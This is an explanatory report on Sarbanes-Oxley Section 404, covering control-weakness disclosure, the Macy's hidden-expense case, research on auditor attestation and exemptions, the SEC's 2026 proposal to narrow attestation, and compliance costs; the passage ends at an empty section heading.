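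The researchers suggest that disclosure makes it harder for managers to plead ignorance. Shareholders who sue over misleading accounts have to show intent. Suppose the manufacturer reports in March that nobody reliably approves its large payments, and in November it restates because staff paid forged invoices. The shareholders' lawyers can point to the March report as proof that executives knew about the risk. If the company had reported effective controls, the executives could say that the forgeries surprised them. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, a UConn School of Business article about the study, David Weber, one of the researchers, says the SEC also finds it much easier to pursue a company whose managers admitted a problem in advance.

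In principle, the false report could itself bring a penalty. Federal law forbids companies to make untrue statements about material facts, and Rice and colleagues argue that this covers control reports. But judging whether a control works is partly a matter of opinion, so a prosecutor would have to show that managers did not honestly believe it worked. The researchers concede that this makes strict enforcement difficult.

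Rice and colleagues' explanation fits awkwardly with the fraud study. If an earlier admission is so useful for proving intent, lawyers should quote it, yet Donelson and colleagues found it in only three of 36 complaints. The admission might still matter without being quoted, for example by helping the SEC choose which companies to investigate. The samples also differ, since most restatements do not involve fraud. Still, the scarcity of citations is a reason to doubt that the penalties arise mainly in the way Rice and colleagues propose.

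Companies that disclose weaknesses may also have been in worse shape beforehand. Rice and Weber found that financially troubled companies are more likely to report weaknesses, and such companies attract lawsuits and lose executives for many reasons. Some of the turnover may not be a penalty, because a board that takes a weakness seriously enough to disclose it may also decide to hire a better chief financial officer, which would count as substantive compliance. Controlling for the severity of the restatement reduces these concerns but does not remove them.

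The comparison also leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate. For them, disclosure may have prevented a lawsuit. The study therefore doesn't show whether disclosure helps companies on average, only that it offers no protection if they have to restate anyway. The finding that silent companies escaped extra penalties is firmer than the finding that those that disclosed suffered, because it doesn't depend on the disclosing companies being otherwise similar. Weber said of the penalties for disclosure, "That's certainly no way to encourage the candor the law envisions." Rice and colleagues conclude that enforcement is "unlikely to provide strong incentives for compliance," which may be why most restating companies had claimed effective controls.

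Matthew Ege, who co-wrote the fraud study, thinks some managers may also stay silent because they are committing fraud and an adverse report would be a sign of it. He thinks the study's finding should give regulators more incentive to penalize companies that fail to report.

### Three years of hidden expenses at Macy's

At Macy's, the department store chain, a weakness went unreported in several control reports, apparently without senior managers knowing about it. In a quarterly report filed on December 12, 2024, Macy's disclosed that one employee had deliberately understated its delivery expenses from the fourth quarter of 2021 through the third quarter of 2024. The employee had made false ledger entries and falsified the supporting documents. Fortune (2024) put the total at $151 million and reported that the employee had made one mistake and then spent years covering it up.

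OPB's *Macy’s says employee hid up to $154 million in expenses* (2024) reports that Macy's recorded about $4.36 billion of delivery expenses over the same period, so the hidden amount was roughly 3.5% of the total. The company said it had found no effect on its cash management or supplier payments, and no sign that other employees were involved.

Macy's was large enough to need auditor attestation in each of the three fiscal years that ended while the false entries were accumulating. Investors learned of the weakness only when the company was preparing its accounts for the quarter that ended in November 2024. Management then revised its assessment for the year ended February 3, 2024, to conclude that its controls had not been effective.

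The fault was in the design of Macy's controls. The company already had controls over manual entries for delivery expenses and over the reconciliation of the amounts it owed, but they did not allow for an employee who set out to get around them, or ensure that anyone checked whether the underlying information was reliable. An auditor who redid such a reconciliation using falsified documents could find that everything matched. Similarly, the manufacturer's three-way check on invoices would pass a forged bill if the warehouse record were forged too.

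Macy's judged the error immaterial to its earlier accounts, even though the control weakness behind it was material. The rules allow this, so the company revised its past figures without amending the reports already filed, according to its *Quarterly Results* page. By February 1, 2025, seven weeks after disclosing the weakness, Macy's had declared it repaired, and its auditor, KPMG, gave the controls a clean opinion.

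Because of this timing, the adverse verdict appeared in a quarterly report, between two annual reports that described the controls as effective. A researcher who collected verdicts only from annual reports would count no material weakness at Macy's in either year. The case also shows a limit to what tougher penalties for silence could achieve. Nothing in the filings suggests that managers knew about the weakness and hid it, so a penalty would have led to an earlier warning only if it had made them, or KPMG, look harder for problems.

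## Whether an outside audit adds to management's own report

Managers and outside auditors almost never disagree in public about whether a company's controls work. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to free most companies from auditor attestation, reports that SEC staff compared the two verdicts at every company in their data that had both and found two disagreements. Auditors may add nothing to what managers would have reported anyway, or they may do their most useful work before either report appears, by finding weaknesses that management then has to fix or disclose. The filings would look the same in both cases, so researchers need to study companies that report on their controls without an auditor's opinion.

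Those companies still have an auditor for their accounts. The auditor must learn how the controls work, judge whether the relevant ones are well designed, check that staff have put them in place, and tell management and the audit committee in writing about any material weakness found during the audit. At the manufacturer, the auditor would probably still follow the $82,000 steel payment through the system, but could skip the test of 25 payments and check the supplier balances directly. Studies of the exemptions therefore measure what the extra testing and the published opinion add to an ordinary audit.

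### What the exemptions let researchers compare

The rules have treated similar companies differently in three ways, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | Companies with the heavier duty | Companies with the lighter duty | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 million public float, 2004 to 2007 | Management report and attestation | Neither | Section 404 as a whole |
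| $75 million public float, after late 2007 | Management report and attestation | Management report only | Attestation alone |
| $100 million revenue, since 2020 | Management report and attestation | Management report only, after years of both | Removing attestation |

Iliev's 2010 study belongs in the first row. It found more cautious accounting, higher audit costs and lower share returns just above the $75 million line. Companies below the line had no Section 404 duties at the time, so none of these effects can be credited to the audit alone.

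The threshold does not divide companies perfectly. Some below it pay for attestation voluntarily, and a company that has crossed it keeps the duty until its float falls well below $75 million. Researchers allow for this with a division:

effect of attestation = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of companies with attestation

Suppose 90% of companies just above the line have attestation, compared with 20% just below it, and audit fees are $70,000 higher just above the line. The difference in attestation is 70 percentage points, so attestation adds an estimated $70,000 ÷ 0.7, or $100,000, to the audit fees of a company that gets it.

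This works only if companies do not choose which side of the line to be on. A manufacturer with a float of $78 million could stay exempt by having its founder buy $5 million of stock from outside shareholders, or by borrowing instead of selling new shares. If companies with weak controls are the most eager to do this, more of them will end up below the line, and attestation will look more useful than it is. It will look less useful than it is if the companies staying below the line are well run and just resent the fee.

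Some companies kept themselves small enough to stay under the threshold. Studies that the SEC cites found an unusual number of companies with a public float just under $75 million in the early years, though Dharmapala (2022) found that this cluster had virtually disappeared by the 2010–2015 period. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) examined 1992 to 2018 and found clusters below three different regulatory thresholds, with companies staying under them mostly by replacing equity with debt. Researchers can reduce the bias this causes by grouping companies by their float from before the threshold was known, but the groupings become less accurate as companies grow or shrink.

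### Whether managers report weaknesses without an auditor's opinion

Small companies began filing management reports in late 2007, without an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. In *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, Kinney and Shepardson (2011) compared them with somewhat larger companies whose first management reports, from 2004, had come with such an opinion. The small companies disclosed more material weaknesses once they started reporting, and their audit fees rose much less than fees had at the larger companies. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that a management report combined with an ordinary audit might be a cost-effective alternative to an internal control audit for small companies.

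Companies that disclose more may still not disclose everything. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated the effects of exempt companies reporting weak controls as effective. It also estimated how much exempt companies saved by comparing the growth of their audit fees with that of non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014 (freewritings.law, 2018). Among companies worth less than $300 million, attestation added about $73,000 a year to audit fees. The estimated total saving for exempt companies from 2007 to 2014 was $388 million.

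They weigh two losses against this. Companies that had not disclosed their weaknesses did not repair them, and their operating performance was lower by a total of $719 million. Their share prices also stayed too high for longer, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. The two figures should not be added together, because part of the fall in value presumably reflects the poor performance, and because a delayed fall mostly moves money between shareholders, with those who sell before the bad news gaining at the buyers' expense.

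The $719 million in lost performance alone is nearly twice the $388 million saved in audit fees. At $73,000 per annual report, those savings correspond to about 5,300 reports, so the lost performance averages roughly $136,000 per report. But only the companies that misreport bear that loss. If one in ten did, each would lose about $1.4 million a year, while the rest would save their fees. An exemption can therefore lose more than it saves in total and still benefit most of the companies that receive it.

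The estimate of lost performance depends on correctly identifying companies that had a weakness but reported none, either because they hid it or because they missed it. It also has the same problem as the repair studies, since a company that is losing customers may have weak controls and poor results without one causing the other. The fee saving is much easier to measure, although the GAO warned in 2025 that companies do not itemize what they pay for attestation.

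Few exempt companies choose to buy the audit. Up to 7% did between 2005 and 2011, and under 6% did in 2024. In 2013 the GAO urged the SEC to consider making companies disclose whether they had obtained the audit. Annual reports now include a check box for this, but uptake has not risen. The low uptake suggests that investors do not reward the audit enough to cover its price. It is weaker evidence that the audit has no value to shareholders, because managers with something to hide have a strong reason not to volunteer, and because some of the benefit, such as general confidence in the market, goes to people outside the company.

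Exempt companies are not shy about admitting weaknesses. The SEC compared companies by their current legal category:

| Public float | Attestation | Managers reporting ineffective controls, 2021–24 | Of those reporting them in 2024, share that had done so four years running | Companies with a Big R restatement, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly $700 million or more | Required | 5.2% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
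| Mostly $75 million to $700 million | Required for most | 15.7% | 29.7% | 4.8% |
| Mostly below $75 million | Not required | 41.8% | 69.1% | 5.4% |

(The last two restatement figures leave out newly listed companies with their own exemption. Companies with a float of up to $700 million also fall in the bottom row if their revenue is below $100 million.)

More than two-thirds of the exempt companies that reported weak controls in 2024 had reported them every year since 2021. Section 404 was supposed to make disclosing weak controls unpleasant enough that companies would fix them, but these companies evidently did not. Many are tiny, and a business with one accountant can't divide duties between two people. The table therefore shows that a management report often leads to no repairs, but not that attestation would have led to them.

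The restatement column is more favorable to the exemption. Exempt companies reported weak controls far more often than companies in the middle row but restated only slightly more often. One reason is that many exempt companies, such as young drug developers, have little or no revenue, so there are fewer chances to make a material mistake in their accounts.

### Whether controls and accounts are better with the audit

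Auditors make a company correct the errors they find, whether or not it repairs the controls that missed them, so a company with poor controls can still publish accurate annual accounts. Schroeder and Shepardson (2016), in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?*, avoided this problem by judging controls from accounting figures that had not yet been audited. They found that the quality of these figures improved at companies that became subject to the control audit, but saw little sign of improvement at companies where only management began reporting on controls.

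This is some of the best evidence for attestation because it bears directly on how the company runs between audits. If the manufacturer's staff lose track of supplier bills every spring, its first-quarter profit will be wrong even if the auditor corrects the annual accounts the next January. But noisy accruals are an indirect sign of such errors, and a volatile business can also produce them.

Schroeder and Shepardson also co-wrote a study that points the other way. *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2019) compared small companies whose auditors examined both the controls and the accounts with similar companies whose auditors examined only the accounts. Financial reporting was worse at the companies with both audits.

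Their explanation starts from the fact that auditors who find that the controls work can do fewer direct checks of the accounts. Suppose that 5% of the manufacturer's supplier balances are wrong. An auditor who distrusts the controls and checks 60 balances has a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). One who has tested 25 signatures, found them in order and cut the sample to 20 balances has a 64% chance. The smaller sample is sensible if the controls are effective, but if the auditor tested them badly, the audit of the controls weakens the audit of the accounts.

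Part of the gap could also come from detection, because auditors who examine controls may be more likely to uncover old errors. Their clients would then restate more often even if they had made no more errors than other companies. Detection would not explain the whole result if other signs of quality also worsened, but it is a reason not to conclude that the control audit makes accounts worse in general.

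McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited have tested attestation twice. Their first paper, which they summarized on CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019, used the $75 million threshold and covered companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Companies with attestation paid 50% more in audit fees. Their selling, general and administrative expenses, which the researchers used as a rough measure of the internal cost, were 25% higher. The extra audit fees shrank for a couple of years and then returned, although regulators had predicted that costs would fall as companies gained experience.

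The researchers found that companies with only a management report disclosed weaknesses slightly more often than companies that also had an auditor's attestation, and their disclosures were no worse at predicting restatements. One explanation is that auditors get the worst weaknesses fixed before year-end, leaving only minor ones to report. In that case, the accounts of companies with attestation should have been more reliable, but the researchers found no improvement in restatements or abnormal accruals.

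The second paper examined the SEC's 2020 decision to exempt most companies with revenue below $100 million. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement*, compared the change at these companies with the change over the same years at companies just above the revenue line:

effect of exemption = (after − before at exempted companies) − (after − before at companies still covered)

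Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as the pandemic. Exempted companies rarely kept the audit, and the researchers found no evidence that these companies had more material weaknesses, more misstatements or larger abnormal accruals.

The result on material weaknesses is less reassuring than the other two. After 2020, managers at the exempted companies reported without an accompanying auditor's opinion. If controls got worse but managers also became less likely to notice or admit it, the number of reported weaknesses could have stayed the same. Misstatements are a better test but a slow one, because companies can take years to find and correct an error, and staff at a company audited in 2019 would still know its procedures in 2020.

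### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Kinney and Shepardson examined whether managers would disclose control weaknesses. Schroeder and Shepardson studied figures before the auditor had corrected them, while McCallen and colleagues mostly studied figures after correction. The latter two results could both be right, because a control audit could improve a company's quarterly figures without improving its audited annual accounts, where an ordinary audit would have caught the same errors. Ge and colleagues examined damage to operating performance, which can occur even if a company never restates its accounts.

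Studies of attestation may also include too few companies to detect a real effect. Suppose 5% of companies without attestation have a material misstatement, and attestation cuts this to 4%. Many investors would welcome a one-fifth reduction in serious errors. But with 500 companies on each side of a threshold, chance would typically move the measured difference by about 1.3 percentage points, more than the effect itself. Researchers would need roughly 6,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the SEC counts only about 6,000 registrants. Using several years of data helps somewhat, but a company's reports in successive years are not independent. A finding of "no evidence of a decline" therefore rules out a large deterioration but not a modest one.

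The extra fees, by contrast, are large and occur at every company with attestation, so researchers can measure them precisely with quite small samples. The literature may therefore make attestation look worse than it is, because studies will detect the cost but may miss a benefit of similar value.

The companies near the thresholds are also unusual. A business with a $75 million float, or one with a larger float and little revenue, may have simple accounts that an ordinary audit covers well. These results don't show how attestation works at a company worth $1.5 billion with subsidiaries in a dozen countries.

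The audits also changed over the period. In McCallen and colleagues' first paper, the extra fees fell significantly in 2009 and 2010, and the extra overheads became too small to distinguish from zero. Both returned to about their early levels from 2011. The researchers connect the drop to regulators' worry that companies had grown less attentive to their controls, and the recovery to pressure from PCAOB inspectors.

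### Who checks the auditors

PCAOB inspectors select some of an audit firm's recent audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supports the firm's opinion. In 2010 they began to examine audits of controls more closely. The PCAOB's report on that year's inspections of eight large US firms, published in December 2012, covered 309 audits that combined an opinion on the accounts with one on controls. In 46 of them, or 15%, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on controls. The rate rose to 22% in the 2011 inspections.

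A failed inspection means that the auditor had no adequate basis for saying the client's controls were effective. It does not show that the controls were weak, just as the manufacturer's unsigned payments did not show that anyone had stolen money. Inspectors pick audits that look risky, so the 15% overstates the failure rate across all audits.

Among other things, the inspectors complained that auditors tested managers' reviews poorly. When the manufacturer's controller signs off the month's large payments, an auditor has to find out what the controller looked for and what size of discrepancy would have prompted a question. Some auditors had only obtained evidence that the review took place. Others had relied on computer-generated reports without checking that the reports were complete and accurate. These are the same box-ticking faults that critics find in companies' own compliance.

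In 39 of the 46 audits, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. This supports Bhaskar and colleagues' explanation for their result, which was that auditors who wrongly trusted the controls did too little direct checking to make up for it.

Inspections seem to have improved control audits. DeFond and Lennox found the rise in adverse opinions at audit firms whose control audits inspectors had cited for more deficiencies. Those firms also raised their fees. The additional adverse opinions went mostly to clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that auditors were not failing clients indiscriminately to protect themselves from inspectors.

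The finding also helps explain why researchers who average over many years find so little benefit from attestation. Its quality rose and fell with how closely anyone was checking, so an average for 2004 to 2015 mixes the careful and careless audits that companies paid for.

So how much checking investors get depends partly on the inspectors, whose priorities change with their leadership, and not only on the legal duty to hire an outside auditor. The PCAOB has also rewritten QC 1000, its standard for how audit firms supervise their own work. The SEC approved amendments to the standard in early November 2026, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

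### The 2026 proposal to exempt most companies

Cunningham told Congress in 2025 that an evidence-based reassessment of Section 404(b) was overdue. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to exempt most of the companies still subject to the attestation requirement. The proposal would abolish the middle category, which covers companies with floats of roughly $75 million to $700 million, and require attestation only in the top category. To enter that category, a company would need a float of at least $2 billion for two years running, up from $700 million in one year, and would need to have filed public reports for 60 months, up from 12.

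About 81% of registrants would then have no attestation duty under SEC rules, up from about 54%. Of the 1,596 companies that would become exempt, 964 are in the top category today. Some banks would still need an auditor's report on their controls under separate deposit insurance rules. Every company would still have to produce a management report and have its accounts audited.

The SEC accepts that attestation makes management's reports more reliable and that many companies would lose this benefit. It argues that attestation costs smaller companies too much and that lower costs would encourage more businesses to go public and stay public. Investors would gain from this, since public companies disclose far more than private ones. The companies still covered would account for about 93.5% of the market's total public float. The newly exempt companies would be larger and better established than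 those already exempt, so they are less likely to have weak controls and more likely to have analysts, journalists and big institutional investors watching them.

A problem with the last argument, which the SEC concedes in a footnote, is that these companies' controls may be good partly because auditors have been examining them. The SEC also acknowledges that most of the research dates from the first years of the mandate and concerns smaller companies, which limits its predictive value here.

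The argument about cost is strongest for the smallest companies. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that small companies paid proportionately more for the control audit even after the PCAOB relaxed its standard in 2007, though they noted that this does not prove the costs exceed the benefits. Investors seem to have seen a similar difference. Zhang (2007), whom the SEC cites, compared companies given longer and shorter delays before attestation. Among the smallest (median market value $22 million), those with the longer delay gained 1.3% in value relative to the others. Among larger ones (median $509 million), the difference was not significant.

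The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026), reports the further argument that the $2 billion threshold would restore the top category to about the share of companies it covered when the SEC created it over 20 years ago. That is a fair reason to update the category but a poor reason to narrow attestation, which at that time also applied to companies in the middle category.

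### What the savings estimate leaves out

The SEC expects the whole proposal to save companies $1.87 billion a year, most of it from shorter reports and other relief unrelated to controls. For attestation alone, it estimates that each company would save 375 hours of staff time and $202,500 in outside fees. At the SEC's rate of $616 an hour for staff time, that comes to $433,500 per company, or about $690 million a year for the 1,596 companies it expects to be exempted. The SEC's total for attestation is somewhat higher because it applies the saving to 1,892 annual reports.

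The fee estimate is rough. The SEC took the $135,000 it had used for the low-revenue exemption in 2020 and multiplied it by 1.5 for inflation. Larger companies pay higher audit fees, so the true saving could be greater.

Against the $1.87 billion saving, the SEC lists costs of $73,920 a year, all for the time some companies would spend on a new duty to disclose unresolved comments from SEC staff. The figure includes nothing for undetected weaknesses, later restatements or a higher cost of capital. The SEC discusses these harms at length but says it lacks the data to put a dollar value on many of them. The $1.87 billion is therefore a saving in compliance costs, not the proposal's net benefit.

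Whether attestation is worth its cost depends on the company's size and on how much attestation lowers the chance of a serious control failure. Suppose such a failure lowers a company's value by 5%. A company worth $1.5 billion would lose $75 million, so attestation at $433,500 a year pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of failure by about 0.6 of a percentage point. A company worth $100 million would lose only $5 million, so even if it paid half as much for the audit, attestation would have to lower the chance by more than four points. On these numbers, the existing exemption for small companies is much easier to defend than extending it to companies worth nearly $2 billion. However, an effect of 0.6 of a point is too small for any of the threshold studies to have detected.

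### Objections to the proposal

George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simplifying the categories but urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal as written. In a comment letter, Georgiev (2026) calculated that about 1,600 companies would drop attestation, or 58% of those that now provide it. The SEC puts the share at about 60%.

Georgiev's most telling examples come from the five-year seasoning rule, which applies to companies of any size. GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with about 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion, recently split from General Electric. It would be exempt until five years after the split, although it had been part of a public company for decades and already has an auditor's opinion on its controls. Reddit, with a float of $21 billion, would also be exempt. Georgiev asks the SEC at least to let companies already in the top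 category keep their status, and to set a much shorter period for large spin-offs.

These cases result from a flaw in the seasoning rule, which the SEC could fix without giving up the $2 billion threshold. His other objections are to the threshold itself. The SEC is reassured that 93.5% of market value would stay covered, but Georgiev replies that securities law protects investors in each company, not investors in the market as a whole. Someone with a diversified fund would barely notice if one of the companies in the remaining 6.5% failed, but someone who held shares only in that company would get no help from good controls elsewhere.

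He also doubts that the change would lead many companies to go public, and calls the evidence mixed at best. The SEC's own review of the research includes the study by Ewens and colleagues, which found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies. Attestation in particular is unlikely to deter many new listings, because most newly public companies are already exempt from it for up to five years.

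When Congress exempted small companies in 2010, it used categories that the SEC defines. The SEC reads this as allowing it to change the exemption by redrawing the categories. Georgiev questions whether Congress meant to let the agency exempt most public companies this way. He invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political significance.

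The SEC took comments until July 20, 2026, and the proposal was still pending at the end of October. Gibson Dunn explains that if a final rule took effect in 2027, a company that no longer met the tests for the top category could leave it that year, based on its float from 2025 and 2026.

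## What compliance costs and who is paid for it

Public companies pay for Section 404 mainly through staff time and fees to outside firms. Companies may also bear indirect costs, such as when they pass up an investment or stay off the stock market to avoid the requirement. These costs are hard to measure because auditors rarely itemize what the control audit adds to their bill, and companies use much of the same software and staff for other purposes, according to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Published figures also count different things, so they range from under $100,000 to more than $7 million a year.

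### The first estimates

When the SEC wrote its rules, it estimated that management's own report under Section 404(a) would cost each company $91,000. It said it lacked the information to estimate what auditors would charge. Companies in the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, then spent an average of $5.9 million each in the first year, according to a Charles River Associates survey cited by Coates and Srinivasan. One critic told Congress that the SEC had been wrong by a factor of 48, which Coates and Srinivasan consider unfair because the estimate covered only management's report.

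Even for internal work, though, the estimate was realistic only for small companies. In the SEC's 2009 survey, companies with a management report but no attestation had a median cost of $111,000 in the year before the 2007 reforms, close to the estimate. Their mean cost was $425,000, so some paid far more. Companies with attestation spent an average of about $2 million, not counting the control audit, which was more than 20 times the estimate.

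Estimates of first-year costs also differ. Cunningham, citing a survey by the same consultancy, gives $7.3 million for larger companies and $1.5 million for smaller ones. Any first-year figure overstates the lasting cost, because audit fees were already rising before the Act, some companies were catching up on controls that the 1977 law required, and staff had to document each process from scratch only once.

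Total costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year and by about another quarter after the 2007 reforms, in the surveys that Coates and Srinivasan review. Applying both reductions to $5.9 million gives $2.7 million to $3.8 million. That is a rough figure, since the surveys covered different companies, but the SEC found a similar level. Its averages for companies with attestation were:

| Cost per company | Before the 2007 reforms | After | Change |
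|---|---|---|---|
| Control audit | $821,000 | $652,000 | −21% |
| Outside vendors | $438,000 | $311,000 | −29% |
| Internal staff and other costs | About $1.61 million | About $1.37 million | −15% |
| Total | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | −19% |

(The third row is the total minus the first two.)

Internal work was the largest cost and fell the least. A few big spenders pull up these averages; the median company's total fell from $1.19 million to $1.04 million. The savings were clearest at medium and large companies. Among companies with less than $75 million in public float that had attestation anyway, the average fell from $769,000 to $690,000, a drop that could be due to chance.

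### What companies pay today

Most of the recent figures come from firms that sell control services. In 2023, Protiviti surveyed more than 500 people at companies that comply with the Act, and the GAO reports the results. Internal costs averaged $1 million to $1.3 million at companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and about $1.8 million at larger ones. Companies with a single location averaged about $700,000, compared with $1.6 million for those with ten or more. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, put average spending in 2023 at $1.6 million and average time at 11,800 hours, equivalent to about six people working full time for a year.

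Protiviti has given two accounts of the trend. Its representatives told the GAO that internal costs had stayed fairly flat from 2016 to 2023, which they attributed to outsourcing and cheaper labor abroad. But in a 2024 paper that Cunningham quotes, the firm wrote that hours and costs "continue to increase." The averages he cites from its surveys rose about 12%, from $1.34 million in 2016 to around $1.5 million more recently. US consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between 2016 and 2023, so spending probably fell after inflation, even though respondents reported working more hours. Protiviti also sells help with compliance, which gives it a reason to emphasize the growing workload.

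Many of those who pay for compliance say that costs are rising. An audit committee member told the GAO that the auditor's time testing controls at one company had risen from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that audit fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million, well beyond the company's growth. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing requirements. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspections had been consistent. In the GAO's own sample of 98 companies, audit fees did not change significantly from 2019 to 2023. The member's company may be unusual, or most of its increase may have come before 2019, when inspectors were pressing auditors to do more work on controls.

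The GAO also found that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from attestation. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor for a trial run. Companies usually lose the exemption because they have grown, and auditors charge bigger companies more. After allowing for revenue, the GAO found that companies with attestation paid 19% more than exempt ones. Its sample was too small to represent all public companies, but the $219,000 increase is close to the $202,500 in outside fees that the SEC expects each company to save under its 2026 proposal.

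Small companies pay less than large ones in dollars but more as a share of revenue. In 2006, Fox News reported GAO figures showing that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. A company with $50 million in revenue would pay $570,000 at the first rate and $65,000 at the second. These fees cover the whole audit, and part of the gap would exist without Section 404 because even a simple audit has fixed costs.

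### The jump at $75 million

Peter Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) is the best-known attempt to isolate the cost of the mandate. Audit fees were rising generally after Enron, so Iliev compared 2004 fees at companies just above the $75 million public float threshold, which had to comply, with fees at companies just below it, which did not. He also checked that companies keeping their float down did not explain the results.

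Coates and Srinivasan report that audit fees were 86% higher at the companies that had to comply, an increase of about $528,000 for the average one, which had a market value of about $135 million. In the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), fees rose from $370,700 to $882,300, or 138%. The dollar increases are nearly the same, but the percentages differ because the 86% figure implies higher fees without the mandate, about $614,000. The safest summary is that Section 404 added about half a million dollars to the audit bill in its first year. Cunningham cites Iliev for a combined cost in fees and lost market value "as high as 167%," but doesn't say what this is a percentage of.

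In the draft, Iliev found that companies that had to comply used more cautious accounting, with $8.8 million less in abnormal accruals, a large sum for businesses of this size. Managers may have stopped inflating profits, which would be a benefit. They may also have become overcautious under closer auditing and understated profits, which would mislead investors too.

The market value of small companies fell on balance. A back-of-the-envelope calculation shows how large a fall the fees alone could justify:

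value lost = yearly cost ÷ yearly return investors require

If investors expected the company to pay $528,000 a year forever and wanted a 10% return, the company would be worth $5.28 million less, or 3.9% of $135 million. But investors in 2004 did not know that the PCAOB would relax its standard in 2007, so they may have marked shares down for costs that companies never incurred. They also had little evidence yet of any benefits.

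Later estimates of the extra audit fee are lower than Iliev's 86%. McCallen and colleagues reported 50% on CLS Blue Sky Blog, and the GAO reported 19%, though the GAO's sample probably consists of larger companies. If $219,000 was a 13% increase, typical fees were already about $1.7 million. These lower estimates make Iliev's figure a poor guide to what a mid-sized company pays for attestation today.

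### Companies that left the stock market

If compliance costs a company more than its listing is worth, the company should leave the public market. It can "go private" by having a buyer acquire all its shares, or "go dark" by canceling its SEC registration and ending its reports while outsiders still own shares.

The evidence that the Act drove companies to go private is weak. Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007), one of several studies that Coates and Srinivasan review, found more going-private deals in the 33 months after the Act, mostly among tiny companies with a median value of $23 million. These companies were far below the $75 million threshold and would never have needed attestation, although their owners could not have known that at the time. Going-private deals followed a similar trend in the United Kingdom, where the Act did not apply to most companies. Another study compared deals for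 US and foreign companies and found an increase only among US companies worth less than $30 million. Buyers of larger companies often financed the deals with bonds that kept the company subject to the Act. They would have avoided such bonds if escaping the Act had been their main aim.

Going dark is easier to link to Section 404. Leuz and colleagues (2008) counted 370 companies that went dark from 2002 to 2004 (about 123 a year), compared with 114 from 1998 to 2001 (about 29 a year). They used the dates when the SEC phased in the rules and extended small companies' exemption, so a general change in the economy is a less likely explanation. Companies that went dark performed worse than others and had weaker accounts and boards. The public market may be safer without them, but their remaining shareholders no longer receive regular reports.

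Cunningham believes similar pressures are returning and cites four large companies that recently went private or agreed to do so: Staples, Twitter, Walgreens and Nordstrom. Section 404 probably mattered little to any of them. Elon Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter, and even $2 million a year for control work would be less than 0.01% of that price.

### Fewer new listings

An average of 310 companies a year went public through an initial public offering (IPO) in the United States from 1980 to 2000, but only 99 a year did so afterwards, according to *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?* (Gao, Ritter and Zhu, 2013). The fall was steepest among small companies, which is consistent with compliance costs being the cause, but small listings dropped in 2001, the year before Congress passed the Act, and did not recover after Congress exempted small companies from attestation in 2010. Gao and colleagues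 think that selling a young company to a larger one has become more profitable than growing it alone, because the larger company can bring its product to market faster.

The Act may still have contributed. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study in which small private companies in the United States became more likely, after the Act passed, to sell themselves to another company instead of listing, while similar British companies did not. But in a 2003 survey of 336 chief financial officers, those whose companies were considering a listing did not see Section 404 as a significant concern.

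Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, estimated the cost of regulation from the clusters of companies just below its thresholds. If many companies forgo raising more money from shareholders to stay below a threshold, they must consider the rules above it expensive. In the working paper, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules, including but not limited to Section 404, together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value. The published version examines three rules separately, and the least expensive costs 1.2%.

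According to Columbia Business School, Ewens and Xiao calculated that regulatory costs account for about 7.3% of the fall in listings, and that listings would have declined even without the costs added since 2000. Gao and colleagues report a drop of 211 listings a year, and 7.3% of that is about 15 companies.

Fewer foreign companies listed in the United States after the Act, and some, mostly smaller and less profitable companies from developed countries, went to London instead. The foreign companies that chose the United States were larger and more often from less developed countries, where investors have weaker legal protection and US oversight is therefore worth more. Coates and Srinivasan report that the total market value of new foreign listings rose, because the larger size of the companies more than made up for the smaller number.

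Exemptions have costs too, because investors pay less for shares when they are uncertain about a company. If a company sells its shares at $10 and they trade at $12 the same day, it has raised $2 a share less than it could have. This gap narrowed for US companies after 2002, but not for Canadian ones. Research reviewed by the GAO found that the gap was wider for newly listed companies that the 2012 JOBS Act exempted from attestation and other duties. Because the Act also relaxed several disclosure rules, the research can't show how much of the difference was due to attestation.

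### Investment and research

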